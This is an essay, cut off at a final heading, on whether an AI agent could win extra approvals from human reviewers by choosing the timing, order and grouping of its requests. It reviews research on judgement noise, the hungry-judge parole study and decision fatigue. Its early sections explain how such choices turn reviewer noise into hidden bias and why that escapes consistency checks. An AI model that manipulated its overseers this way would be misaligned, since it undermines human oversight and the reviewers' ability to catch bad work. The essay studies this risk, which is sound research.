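# How much could an AI sway its overseers through incidental conditions?

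## Incidental conditions and how their influence is measured

An incidental condition is a circumstance of a judgement that carries no information about the case itself, such as the room's temperature, the time of day, the judge's last meal or the previous case. Researchers have looked for the influence of such conditions on judges, doctors and other professionals, because a verdict that depends on them treats somebody unfairly. The same question now arises for AI overseers, who also get tired, hot and bored. An overseer is a person whose approval, rating or review decides what an AI system may do or how its developers train it.

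An AI agent (a program that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) might be working through a backlog of software changes, each of which a human reviewer must approve before it takes effect. The agent writes the changes and chooses when to submit them, in what order, and whether to send them singly or twelve at a time at ten to six in the evening. It always describes its work accurately. How many extra approvals could it get through timing, order and grouping alone?

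There are ordinary commercial reasons to let software set that schedule. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one busy person. A central controller decides which questions to submit and which one the person answers first, and it need not follow the order in which they arrived. In simulated cases, this scheduling policy cut average costs by 18 to 31% against three standard rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct, whenever they come. That is reasonable for a paper about queues, but it means the model can't show whether timing affects the answers. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a design for software built around agents, lets agents request review mid-task and warns that overly frequent or time-pressured requests can make the review worse.

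How much an AI could sway its overseers through incidental conditions depends on three quantities that are easy to confuse: how large the effects of these conditions are when no one controls them, how much deliberate control would add, and the chance that an AI system could learn to control them. Finding a large effect in a courtroom would establish only the first.

### What counts as incidental

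If an agent sends a truthful request at four o'clock instead of ten, the change in timing is not evidence, argument, flattery, deception or a reward. Evidence and argument, such as a test log or a reason for choosing one design over another, bear on whether the work is good. Flattery works through what the agent tells reviewers about themselves. Deception gives the reviewer a false belief, and a reward changes what the reviewer gains by approving.

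It is harder to say whether the AI has done something wrong. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines manipulation as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for instance by exploiting cognitive biases. It treats deception as a type of manipulation but distinguishes manipulation from nudging, which alters the layout of someone's choices. Picking the hour when a reviewer is least careful resembles a nudge in form but has the purpose of manipulation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* address incidental conditions more directly. They list "situational factors" among the things that manipulative techniques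 exploit, give mood-altering background audio as an example, and include systems that manipulate people without any human intending it. The Act bans such techniques only where they cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

Whether a condition is incidental does not depend on the agent's purpose. If work reaches an overseer at four o'clock, the condition is the same whether the agent chose that time or the work happened to be ready then. Most discussion of AI influence concerns messages rather than conditions such as timing. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), for example, tests whether one AI agent can sway another by persuasion, deception or coercion.

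Some conditions are hard to classify. A rough test is whether a careful reviewer who knew about the condition and had unlimited time would cite it as a reason for the verdict.

Some deadlines are incidental conditions and others are not. If a server will run out of disk space at noon, the noon deadline is a fact about the case, because it determines how much harm waiting would do. If the agent invents the deadline, that is deception. A harder case is a real deadline that is tight only because the agent finished its work at 9:00 and waited until 11:40 to submit it. The delay is incidental because it is not evidence about the work, but it affects the review by reducing how much evidence the reviewer reads. Researchers who study deadlines therefore have to find out whether people under time pressure judged the same material less well or read less of it.

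The order of cases is incidental only when a case's place in the queue is unrelated to its merit. If a clerk puts the strongest applications first, approvals will fall over the day even if the reviewer never tires, and a reviewer who knows about the sorting is right to expect less of the later files. Critics of the best-known study in this field, on an Israeli parole board, raised a similar objection. If an agent orders its own submissions, their quality could decline as the reviewer tires, and approval rates alone would not separate the two effects.

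Another incidental condition is packaging, or how requests for approval are grouped. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that two coding tools, Claude Code in its default mode and Gemini CLI in its restricted mode, prompt the user on every action. Other tools seek approval for a whole plan or a finished set of changes. If twenty prompts contain exactly what the plan contains, the choice between them is incidental in principle, because a reviewer with a perfect memory could reassemble the plan from the prompts. Real reviewers mostly can't. A tool might ask to read a file of passwords in one prompt and to open a network connection eleven prompts later, and only the plan would show the two requests side by side. In practice, then, packaging also changes what the reviewer knows, and an experiment that compares plans with prompts measures the effect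 of that difference together with the effect of the packaging itself.

### Occasion noise and bias

In McKinsey Quarterly's *Sounding the alarm on system noise*, an interview with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the strategy scholar Olivier Sibony, Kahneman defines bias as the average error in a set of judgements and noise as the variability of the errors. Occasion noise is the part that arises within one person: the same reviewer judges the same case differently on Tuesday and on Thursday. *Precision in the Face of Noise* (2024), which applies these ideas to cancer radiotherapy, traces occasion noise to passing factors such as fatigue or time pressure. It also gives the formula that ties the two kinds of error together:

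mean squared error = bias² + noise²

An agent that sets the conditions can turn a reviewer's noise into bias. Suppose a reviewer scores requests from 0 to 100, and some condition, perhaps the hour, makes the score 5 points too high half the time and 5 points too low the other half. If requests arrive at random, the errors cancel on average, so bias is 0, noise is 5 and the mean squared error is 25. If the agent instead always picks an hour when scores are too high, bias is 5, noise is 0 and the mean squared error is still 25. By this measure the reviewer is as accurate as before, but every error now favours the agent.

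The change would also be hard to notice. An organisation can measure noise by giving several people the same cases and seeing how much their answers vary, but to measure bias it needs to know the right answers, which often come years late or never. In the invented case, a check on the reviewer's consistency would show an improvement.

The standard illustration of inconsistency in professional judgment comes from *Noise* (2021), by Kahneman, Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein. The three compared the prices that different underwriters at an insurance company set for identical policies. According to the passage Arnold Kling quotes in his Econlib review, the median difference was 55%, while 828 executives from various industries had typically expected about 10%. For the company's claims adjusters, who decide payouts, the figure was 43%, according to strategy+business' *How noisy is your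 company?* (2021).

In an earlier article, also titled *Noise*, Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues (2016) took pairs of employees who had assessed the same case and divided the difference between their two figures by the average of the two. For example, if two underwriters quote $725 and $1,275, the difference is $550 and the average is $1,000, so the result is 55%. The overall averages at the two financial firms in the article were 48% and 60%, and people with five or more years in the job disagreed about as much as everyone else.

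These are differences between people. Some underwriters charge more across the board, and some have their own views about particular risks, regardless of the time of day or the room temperature. An agent that could choose its reviewer might exploit such differences, but one that can only choose the moment of review needs the same reviewer's judgments to vary from one occasion to another. Evidence of that variation has to come from people who judge the same case twice.

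Forensic studies have tested how often examiners repeat their own decisions. Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012), in *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, retested 72 examiners after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their match decisions and 90.1% of their non-match decisions. Handwriting examiners were less consistent. Hicklin, Eisenhart and colleagues (2022), in *Accuracy and reliability of forensic handwriting comparisons*, slipped ten repeats into each examiner's hundred comparisons. On a five-step scale from "written by this person" to "not written by this person", examiners repeated their exact answer 68% of the time, while two different examiners gave the same answer 40.4% of the time. Most changes were small, with 92% of second answers falling within one step of the first and 1% moving from one end of the scale to the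 other.

Other professions appear less consistent. In the 2016 article, pathologists' two ratings of the same biopsy had a correlation of 0.61, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Jason Collins, who checked the original paper, puts the figure at 0.63.

These numbers include every cause of a changed verdict, including second thoughts and lapses, so they set only a rough upper limit on the effect of ordinary changes in conditions in those tests. By the book's estimate, occasion noise is often a small share of the total. But an agent might create conditions more extreme than any that occur by accident, and a retest under normal working conditions doesn't measure the effect of those.

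### Reading the size of an effect

Published studies report their effects in several units, and the same effect can look small in one and large in another. Suppose a reviewer judges 1,000 requests in the mornings and 1,000 equally good ones in the afternoons, and approves 200 of the first group and 180 of the second. The approval rate falls from 20% to 18%, which is an absolute fall of 2 percentage points and a relative fall of 10%, since 2 is a tenth of 20.

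Many studies give an odds ratio instead. The odds of approval are the number of approvals divided by the number of refusals. In the morning they are 200/800, or 0.25, and in the afternoon they are 180/820, or about 0.22. Dividing the afternoon odds by the morning odds gives an odds ratio of 0.88, where 1 would mean no difference. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the two approval rates when approvals are rare, but it can mislead badly when they are common. If approvals fall from 90% to 80%, that is a drop of 10 percentage points and a relative fall of 11%, but the odds drop from 9 to 4. The odds ratio is then 0.44, which a hasty reader will take to mean that approvals more than halved. This matters wherever most requests are approved, as tends to be the case with AI agents' permission requests.

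Cohen's d compares scores on a scale. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. Suppose the same reviewer scores each request out of 100 and approves anything above 62. If the average score is 50 in the morning and 49 in the afternoon, with a standard deviation of 14, d is 1/14, or about 0.07. By the psychologist Jacob Cohen's convention, a d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

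With bell-shaped scores, that one-point drop is just enough to produce the fall from 20% to 18%. The twenty or so requests that lost approval were all within a point of the pass mark. They were close cases, in which a small shift can change the decision. Requests far from the mark, such as one that merits 85 or one that merits 30, get the same decision at any hour. An average over all requests therefore understates the effect on close cases and overstates it for the rest. Applying a figure from one profession to another requires knowing how many of the cases in each were close.

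### Why a reported effect may be wrong

Suppose a researcher finds that two-point fall in a company's records and concludes that reviewers grow stricter after lunch. The first danger is confounding, where a third factor varies with both the condition and the decision, so that one falsely appears to cause the other. For example, junior staff might submit their requests in the afternoon, and their work might be weaker. Assigning requests to morning or afternoon at random removes the link between seniority and time of day, so a randomised experiment gives stronger evidence than a much larger set of records.

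Publication bias skews the literature as a whole because journals accept striking results more readily than null ones, and researchers often don't write up null results. A small study reaches statistical significance (usually defined as a result so extreme that it would occur less than 5% of the time if there were no effect) only when its estimate is large. Published small studies therefore tend to overestimate effects, and so does a meta-analysis that pools them.

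Analytic flexibility is the freedom to choose, after seeing the data, when the afternoon begins, which reviewers to exclude and whether to count approvals or scores. Each choice may be defensible, but a researcher who runs twenty independent tests on random data has a 64% chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level, and readers see only the significant results.

A registered report guards against both of these problems. The journal reviews the methods and accepts the study before anyone knows the results, so a null finding still gets published and the researchers commit to one analysis in advance. Registration does not fix a poor design, such as one that relies on confounded records.

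Registered reports often end in a null result, which may mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to find it. A Bayes factor helps to distinguish these cases by comparing how probable the data are under two hypotheses. A factor of 10 in favour of "no effect" means that the data are ten times as likely if the condition does nothing as if it has an effect of the size that the rival hypothesis predicts. A factor near 1 means that the data barely favour either hypothesis. The result depends on the predicted effect size, so data that are strong evidence against a large effect of afternoon work may still be compatible with a fall of 2 percentage points.

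## The parole-board study and the problem of who sets the order

The study that made incidental conditions famous, *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), was observational. It analysed 1,112 rulings that eight Israeli judges made on 50 days over ten months. The judges headed two parole boards, which served four large prisons and handled about 40% of the country's parole requests. A criminologist and a social worker advised each judge. About 78% of the cases were requests for parole, and the rest were for smaller things, such as a transfer to another prison or the removal of a tracking device. A judge decided between 14 and 35 cases a day, at about six minutes each, and learned the details of a case only when the prisoner came in.

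Two meal breaks divided the day into three sessions, and the judge chose when to take them. The first was a sandwich and fruit at around ten in the morning, and the second was lunch, which began between 12:46 and 2:10. Judges ruled in the prisoner's favour about 65% of the time at the start of a session. That share fell to nearly zero by the end and returned to about 65% after the meal.

The "nearly zero" figure comes from the last points on the curve, which rest on very few rulings because a morning session could end after two cases or after 28. The published graph covers the first 95% of the rulings in each session and shows a fall of about 65 percentage points. According to the supporting material, the fall is about 45 points when only the first 80% are included. Nearly half of the "unfavourable" rulings were postponements, usually for about a month. A postponement keeps the prisoner in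 prison, but it doesn't mean the judge found the request to be a bad one.

The decline in favorable rulings remained after statistical controls for the severity of the crime, time served, previous prison terms, rehabilitation plans, sex, ethnicity and each judge's general leniency. All eight judges ruled for prisoners more often at the start of a session than at the end.

Danziger and colleagues suggested that the reason was mental depletion: making decisions uses up a limited mental resource, and people who have run low on it choose the default, which for a parole judge means leaving the prisoner in prison. Refusing did seem to take less work. Favourable rulings took 7.4 minutes on average and unfavourable ones 5.2, and the written verdicts averaged 90 and 47 words respectively. But the researchers were only speculating about depletion. They had not measured the judges' mental resources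 or mood, and they could not separate the effects of food and rest, since every break included a meal. They were more confident that legally irrelevant circumstances can influence rulings.

Kahneman, who edited the paper for the journal, was less guarded in his bestseller *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, where he wrote that "tired and hungry judges tend to fall back on the easier default position".

Daljord, Urminsky and Ureta (2019), in *A Test of the Status Quo Theory of Depletion*, checked that explanation against the original data. If granting parole is the more draining choice, a judge who has already granted several requests in a session should be less likely to grant the next one. Instead, after allowing for the general decline, they found that each earlier grant was associated with a higher chance of parole for the next prisoner. Differences between judges could create some of this pattern,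 so they also estimated the effects for each judge separately. These estimates were much noisier. One of the eight judges fitted the depletion theory, two clearly contradicted it, and the results for the other five were inconclusive. Ordinary tiredness might still have played a part, but a theory that tiredness can make judges either harsher or more lenient is hard to test with these records.

### Who decided the order?

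Danziger and colleagues treated a prisoner's place in the queue as unrelated to the merits of the case because, they wrote, the order depended, with rare exceptions, on when each prisoner's attorney arrived. The attorneys could not follow the proceedings from their waiting room, and the judge chose the breaks without knowing which cases came next. The first three and last three cases of a session were also similar on most of the recorded characteristics. For example, 98.1% of the early prisoners and 98.5% of the late ones had a rehabilitation plan.

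The people involved did not seem to know that a case's position mattered, either. The researchers showed 16 board members three descriptions of how rulings might vary with case order. Fifteen chose "no relation", one thought that the chance of release rose during a session, and nobody chose the pattern found in the data.

If the order of cases depends on when attorneys arrive, it is unclear when prisoners without an attorney are heard. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard raised this problem in a letter to the same journal later in 2011. They had interviewed people who took part in the hearings, including a judge, and reported that the boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break and typically took unrepresented prisoners last. In *Beware the Lure of Narratives*, Chatziathanasiou (2022) quotes their finding that unrepresented prisoners made up about a third of cases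 and succeeded 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with counsel. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard also suspected that attorneys with several clients presented their strongest cases first.

Representation alone could not produce the whole curve. If all represented prisoners went before all unrepresented ones, with cases in random order within each group, the success rate would fall from 35% to 15%, a drop of 20 points and well short of the published one. The rest would require further sorting by merit, such as the habit of putting the strongest cases first, as suggested in the letter.

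In their reply, the original researchers added legal representation to their analysis and reported that case order and the meal break still predicted the rulings. They said that attorneys with several clients were too rare to matter. They also denied that the order depended on the prison, although they had data on the prison of origin for only five of the 50 days. They did not report how much the effect of order shrank after accounting for representation, which was the central number in the dispute. Daljord and colleagues found no sign of sorting in the recorded characteristics, but they concede that nobody can test the assumption of random order in these data, so confounding remains possible.

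### A judge who watches the clock

The size of the effect alone had aroused suspicion. A fall from 65% to 5% corresponds to an odds ratio of 35 or a Cohen's d of 1.96, more than twice the usual threshold for a large effect. The psychologist Daniel Lakens, whom Chatziathanasiou quotes, argued that if hunger affected people this strongly, society "would fall into minor chaos every day at 11:45". That is a good argument against hunger explaining the entire drop, but it doesn't show what caused the drop.

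Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, proposed a source that involves no error by the judge. His simulated judge always gives the correct ruling and never tires, but likes to finish on time. The simulation runs as follows:

1. Generate 10,000 cases in random order, of which about 36% deserve a favourable ruling, as in the real data.
2. Give each case a length. Favourable cases average 7.37 minutes and unfavourable ones 5.21, with random variation around both (a standard deviation of 2 minutes in the main version).
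3. Let the judge work through the list. If the next case would bring the session to 60 minutes or more, the judge takes a break, and that case opens the next session.
4. Calculate the share of favourable rulings at each position, across all sessions.

An invented session, with times rounded to whole minutes, shows what the third step does.

| Case | Correct ruling | Minutes | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
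| 1 | Unfavourable | 5 | 5 |
| 2 | Favourable | 8 | 13 |
| 3 | Unfavourable | 5 | 18 |
| 4 | Unfavourable | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | Favourable | 7 | 31 |
| 6 | Unfavourable | 4 | 35 |
| 7 | Unfavourable | 5 | 40 |
| 8 | Favourable | 8 | 48 |
| 9 | Unfavourable | 6 | 54 |
| Next in line | Favourable | 7 | 61, so it waits |

The waiting case becomes case 1 after the break. If the next case had instead been an unfavourable one lasting five minutes, the judge would have heard it and finished at minute 59. Only a short case could therefore fill position 10 in this session, and short cases are mostly unfavourable.

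By Glöckner's figures, when five minutes remain in a session, 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Out of 1,000 cases that might come next, 360 are favourable and about 43 of those fit, while 640 are unfavourable and about 294 of those fit. So only 13% of the cases the judge takes at that point are favourable, compared with 36% of all cases. Among the cases that wait for the next session, 48% are favourable. Taking only cases that fit therefore lowers the favourable rate before a break and raises it afterward.

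Across all the simulated sessions, the share of favourable rulings started at about 45% and fell towards zero, even though no ruling depended on when the judge reached the case.

This judge needs some idea of how long the next case will take, but Danziger and colleagues had written that judges knew nothing about upcoming cases. Glöckner thought that surface cues, such as the amount of paper or the presence of an attorney, might be enough. He also ran a version without foresight, in which the judge stops only after a case has overrun the limit. That version produced no decline by itself, but a decline of about 15 points appeared when he added a slight correlation between successive rulings and dropped the last 5% of each session, as Danziger and colleagues had done for their graph. Cases that overrun tend to be long, and long cases tend to end in favourable rulings, so trimming the ends of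 sessions removes more favourable rulings than unfavourable ones.

Glöckner estimates that time management could account for 15 to 45 points of a drop of about 65, which leaves 20 to 50 points for other causes, including any non-random ordering. He also admits that his account fits some details poorly. It does not easily explain the high success rate first thing in the morning, because a judge is unlikely to have held a case over from another day. The simulated curve fell sharply at both ends and was fairly flat between them, whereas the real one declined more smoothly. The trimming cannot be the whole explanation either, since Daljord and colleagues kept all 1,112 rulings and still found that a prisoner's chances worsened with each place in the queue.

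### New rulings from the same courts

Two of the original researchers later studied the same setting with two economists, using newly collected files. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 parole rulings from 82 days in 2005, 2006 and 2008. They were studying whether early release affects reoffending, but their method required them to show first that a prisoner's place in the queue affected the ruling. The success rate again fell within sessions, this time from about 60% to about 30%. With controls, each later place lowered a prisoner's chance of success by 1.4 percentage points.

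They also tested the two main objections. The decline appeared among prisoners with and without lawyers. If judges were postponing long cases until after the break, early cases should have taken longer than late ones, but case length barely changed with position. Leaving out either the first three or the last three cases of each session made the decline smaller but did not remove it. These results count against time management as the main cause.

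Who set the order is less clear. Officials cited by Meier and colleagues say the Israel Prison Service assigned it at random, though late vans and lawyers sometimes disrupted it. In the 2011 account, the order depended on when attorneys arrived, while the letter says the boards grouped cases by prison and left unrepresented prisoners until last. The new data also show some sign of sorting. Prisoners among the first three cases of a session were 17 percentage points more likely to have a lawyer than later ones, a gap that random assignment would very rarely produce in a sample of this size.

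Prisoners with lawyers were 18 percentage points more likely to get parole, so a 17-point gap in representation would explain only about 3 points of the difference in rulings. But whatever put the lawyers near the front may have put other advantages there too, and the files may not record all of them. Meier and colleagues calculate that this hidden sorting would have to be more than three times as strong as the sorting on recorded characteristics to account for the whole effect. That makes a real effect of position more likely than it seemed in 2016, though a much smaller one than the original study reported. A study of different courts by an independent team would be a better test than Meier and colleagues' study, which involved two of the original researchers and the same courts.

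### Hungry judges as an argument for machines

Writers on AI and law have often cited the 2011 study in response to worries about biased algorithms, arguing that software may be unfair but doesn't get hungry. Chatziathanasiou, a legal scholar, objects that whether a court should adopt a decision aid depends on weighing the errors it would introduce against those it would remove, and that overestimating human error makes the aid look more useful than it is. If Israeli legislators had handed parole decisions to an algorithm because of the study, they would have taken on new risks, perhaps without fixing any existing problem. He also worries about public trust, on which courts depend. In 2018 the far-right party Alternative für Deutschland cited the study in a Facebook post that recommended hungry judges as a cure for lenient sentencing.

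His verdict that "there is no 'hungry judge' effect" is stronger than the evidence he reviews can support. Glöckner had argued that the effect was overestimated but that there might be a small one, and the 2025 results made a moderate effect of position more plausible, whatever its cause. The policy objection is more convincing. Even if judges do become harsher during a session, a court could give them more breaks without using software.

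### Reordering the same cases

The parole curve is a poor guide to how much someone could gain by controlling the order of cases. Each prisoner in the data appeared at one position, and nobody observed how the same judge would have ruled on the same request an hour earlier. In Glöckner's simulation, the curve falls by about 45 points even though every case's ruling is fixed from the start, so an agent that rearranged the list would gain no approvals. Rearranging would also gain nothing if unrepresented prisoners fare worse because their cases are weaker, since moving them to the front would not make their cases stronger.

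Suppose instead that position does change rulings, by the 1.4 points per place that Meier and colleagues estimate. Moving one request from tenth place to first would improve its chances by about 13 points but push other requests later. If position affects every case equally, reordering a fixed list doesn't change the expected number of approvals. To gain approvals overall, whoever sets the order would have to know which cases are close and put those straight after a break, with the rest later. The parole records can't show how well that would work, because the lawyers surveyed in 2011 rated case order among the least important influences on a ruling and so had no reason to try it.

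## Fatigue and workload

The best-known explanation of the parole curve is that making decisions wears judges down. This explanation belongs to a large body of research on strained decision-makers, much of which doesn't separate conditions that have different causes. A reviewer who has been working since eight in the morning has built up tiredness over the shift. One who slept for four hours is short of sleep even at the first case of the day. One with nine requests open at once is under cognitive load, the demand created by the number and difficulty of the tasks a person is handling at one moment. Cognitive load can be high even early in the shift after a good night's rest.

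Software could affect some of these conditions much more than others. An AI agent can't deprive its reviewer of sleep and has little influence over the length of the shift, but the agents that send requests largely determine how many are waiting at once.

### From ego depletion to decision fatigue

In 1998 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and his colleagues proposed that self-control draws on a limited resource that runs down with use, a state they named ego depletion. Englert and Bertrams (2021), in *Again, No Evidence for or Against the Existence of Ego Depletion*, describe the usual experiment. Half of the participants do a task that demands self-control and half do an easier version. Everyone then does a second task that demands self-control, and if the theory is right, the first group should do worse. Decision fatigue, an extension of this idea, is the hypothesis that making many decisions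 lowers the effort or quality of later ones.

Hundreds of laboratory experiments seemed to support ego depletion. In *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications, and Sifting Signal from Noise*, Hagger and Chatzisarantis (2016) recall that their own meta-analysis had found a medium-sized average effect (Cohen's d = 0.62). Another team then corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects and got an estimate close to zero.

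Hagger and Chatzisarantis responded by organising a replication in 23 laboratories with 2,141 participants. According to *Misguided Effort with Elusive Implications* (Drummond and Philipp, 2017), participants did an easy or a difficult task involving the letter "e" and then a reaction-time test with conflicting cues. The pooled effect was d = 0.04, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.15, which is entirely below the usual threshold for a small effect.

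Defenders of the theory blamed the letter task. Dang (2016), in a commentary on *A Multilab Preregistered Replication of the Ego-Depletion Effect*, pointed out that in Baumeister's version people first got into the habit of crossing out every "e" and then had to override it. The replication left out the habit-forming stage, so perhaps it depleted nobody. The objection is reasonable but came late. The organisers had sought the original researchers' support for the protocol before any laboratory began, according to *Developing an open science ‘mindset’*, a retrospective account of the project. A later test in 36 laboratories, led by the psychologist Kathleen Vohs, a long-standing collaborator of Baumeister's, found an effect of d = 0.06. Englert and Bertrams maintain that this test doesn't settle the matter either.

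The failed replications don't rule out an effect of fatigue on professional decisions, because the laboratory tasks lasted minutes and a nurse's shift lasts most of a day. But if long shifts do change decisions, researchers need a different explanation.

### Tiredness as a price on information

One possible explanation of how fatigue affects decisions comes from economics. Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, based their predictions on rational inattention, a theory in which people weigh the benefit of knowing more about a case against the mental effort needed to find out. In this theory, tiredness increases that effort, so a tired person plans to learn less about each case and relies more on what such cases usually turn out to be.

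In the standard version of the theory, choices follow a formula. For a reviewer who can approve or refuse, it is:

odds of approving this request = (share usually approved ÷ share usually refused) × e^(d/λ)

Here d is how much better approval would be than refusal in this case (negative for a bad request), and λ is the effort it takes to get information. When λ is small, the second factor dominates, so the decision depends mainly on the request's merits. As λ grows, that factor approaches 1 and the overseer increasingly gives the usual answer.

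Suppose that 80% of requests are good and that a mistake in either direction carries a penalty of 4 units. With λ at 1, a reviewer who follows the theory approves 81% of all requests, including 7% of the bad ones. If tiredness doubles λ to 2, overall approvals rise only to 89%, but the reviewer now approves 53% of the bad requests. These numbers are invented and don't measure how much tiredness raises λ in real people, but they illustrate how a modest change in the overall approval rate can hide a large change in approvals of bad requests. An overworked reviewer also need not become stricter. People fall back on whatever answer is usual, which for a parole judge is refusal and for someone approving an AI agent's routine requests is probably approval.

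### Swedish nurses at both ends of a shift

Andersson and colleagues tested the theory of decision fatigue on nurses at 1177, Sweden's telephone line for medical advice. These specialist nurses take about 21 calls in a typical shift of six to eight hours. For each call, they rate how urgently the patient needs to be seen in person, on a five-step scale from "wait" to "immediately". The work is repetitive and requires skill, so it ought to be a good place to look for decision fatigue.

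The study was a registered report, and the team had first explored a pilot set of 203,100 judgements to find fair comparisons. The new data covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses in the autumns of 2021 and 2022.

The main comparison used the early afternoon, when shifts overlapped. At three o'clock, some nurses were near the end of a shift that had begun between six and nine, while others had just started. Both groups took calls from the same pool, roughly in order of arrival, and the same nurses worked both kinds of shift. On average, nurses on the morning shift had worked 6.5 hours and handled 25.6 calls, compared with 0.6 hours and 4.2 calls for those on the afternoon shift. Only 9,648 calls met the conditions for this comparison, so the evidence comes from a far smaller sample than the headline total.

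A second comparison used busy runs of calls before and after a break. Each run had at least five calls, with no more than five minutes between calls.

The team predicted that tired nurses would more often choose their personal default, the rating they give most often to that type of complaint. It also predicted that they would give higher urgency ratings, since sending a patient to be seen is a safe way to end a call without asking further questions. The results below include credible intervals, which are ranges that contain the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the model.

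| Comparison | Outcome | Estimate (95% credible interval) | Bayes factor for no effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of shift against start | Chose personal default | Odds ratio 1.07 (0.94 to 1.20) | 67 |
| End of shift against start | Urgency rating | d = 0.05 (−0.002 to 0.102) | 22 |
| Before a break against after | Chose personal default | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.77 to 1.06) | 26 |
| Before a break against after | Urgency rating | d = −0.04 (−0.10 to 0.02) | 48 |

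Both estimates around breaks are in the opposite direction from what the fatigue hypothesis predicts, and the two across shifts are in the predicted direction but tiny. Andersson and colleagues also found almost no difference in how often tired nurses consulted others. Tired nurses' calls were slightly shorter at the end of a shift but slightly longer before a break, a pattern with no simple explanation.

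The team planned to detect effects as small as d = 0.20, equivalent to nurses making a given choice 50% of the time instead of 40%. In simulations with the sample they obtained, the shift comparison detected an effect of that size almost every time, and the comparison around breaks did so about 90% of the time.

### How much the null result rules out

The Bayes factors overstate the evidence against a fatigue effect because the hypothesis that fatigue has an effect was very vague. The model let the difference between tired and fresh nurses vary with a standard deviation of 10 rating points, on a scale that spans only 4. Most of the differences it allowed were therefore impossible, and almost any realistic result would have counted in favour of no effect.

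The urgency ratings at the end of a shift show how much the Bayes factor depends on the effect size that the rival hypothesis predicts. Tired nurses' ratings were 0.071 points higher, with a standard error of 0.038. That difference would be significant in an ordinary one-sided test, at about p = 0.03, yet the published Bayes factor is 22 to 1 against an effect. If the rival hypothesis instead predicts differences of around the size the study was looking for (a standard deviation of 0.28 points, or d = 0.20), the Bayes factor is about 1.4 in favour of a fatigue effect, which is hardly any evidence. The equivalent recalculation for personal defaults gives about 2.4 in favour of no effect.

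The credible intervals are a better guide because the vague prior barely affects them. For both outcomes, the upper end of the interval across shifts corresponds to a rise of roughly 4 or 5 percentage points in a choice people make about half the time. So six hours of demanding work almost certainly did not move these nurses' decisions by 10 points, let alone the 65 in the original parole graph. A shift of 2 points would fit the data well. Andersson and colleagues allow that there might be a weaker effect, or one confined to certain settings.

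Their result may not apply to every kind of review. The nurses used software that guided them through questions about each symptom, which could have kept their decisions steady when their attention dipped. The team didn't measure how tired the nurses felt. It also had to infer breaks from gaps between calls, and the nurses may have spent some of those gaps on paperwork.

The design held up under review by researchers with some reason to doubt the outcome. According to the journal's published *Peer Review File*, two of the reviewers were Julia Allan and Mona Maier, who had co-authored a large review of decision fatigue in medicine. They initially objected that an "afternoon" nurse might already be hours into a run of calls. After the team replied, they called the extra explanation reassuring and asked for a narrower definition of a break, which the team adopted.

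### Why time of day looked like fatigue

With a less careful design, the same data would have seemed to show that fatigue raises urgency ratings. In the new data, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 8 a.m., 19.3% at around 6 p.m. and 21.1% at around midnight, and the pilot data had shown a similar rise. Anyone who used the time of day as a measure of fatigue could have reported that the share of top ratings grows by almost a third over a working day.

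But the calls change too. Andersson and colleagues point to the mix of complaints and the opening hours of local clinics. Someone with chest pain calls at midnight, while someone with a mild rash can wait until morning. Comparing two nurses who take calls in the same half-hour removes that difference, and most of the apparent effect of fatigue disappears.

This is a serious problem for the wider literature, much of which uses time of day or time into a shift as a measure of fatigue. *Decision fatigue among military primary care physicians* cites studies in which doctors prescribed more antibiotics as their shifts went on and more opioids for back pain towards the end of the day. Fatigue might well explain these patterns, but they might also arise because patients who book later appointments have different problems or expectations.

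### Surgeons, and the count of positive studies

Some of the researchers who studied nurses had earlier found one of the larger effects in the field. Emil Persson and colleagues examined 848 appointments with eight orthopaedic surgeons at a Swedish clinic (Linköping University, 2019). The surgeons scheduled an operation for 40.2% of the patients they saw early in a shift and 21.7% of those they saw near the end, a relative fall of 46%.

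The researchers interpret this as tired surgeons avoiding big decisions, but there are other possible explanations. Clinics usually book appointments in advance, so staff may have put likely surgical cases first. Booking an operation also requires the surgeon to file a separate record and sometimes carry out a preoperative examination, so a surgeon who is running late has a reason to put it off even when not tired. Persson and colleagues seem to have become more cautious about the number. When they planned the nurse study, they assumed that the literature overstated its effects and aimed to detect an effect half as large.

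A broader tally seems to give more support to the hypothesis of decision fatigue. Maier, Powell and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review of the effects of decision fatigue in healthcare professionals*, found 82 relevant publications, 72 of them quantitative. Researchers reported a significant effect in 45% of the quantitative tests of the hypothesis. If decision fatigue did not exist and every test were sound and published, the figure would be about 5%.

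Those assumptions are doubtful, given publication bias and the shortage of registered studies in this field. Researchers can also count very different changes as fatigue. A doctor who orders fewer tests late in the day may be saving effort, but one who orders more may be avoiding the effort of thinking. Maier and colleagues found that the studies defined decision fatigue inconsistently and measured it poorly. Counting significant results also doesn't measure the size of the effects, and it gives a small study of appointment times the same weight as a large one with near-random assignment.

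One disagreement is harder to explain by loose definitions. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* cites a study in which nurses made more conservative decisions the longer they had worked since their last break. Andersson and colleagues tested for almost the same effect in a similar job and found a slight difference in the opposite direction. Local working practices might explain the conflict, but the study by Andersson and colleagues deserves more weight because it was registered.

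### Cognitive load in an emergency department

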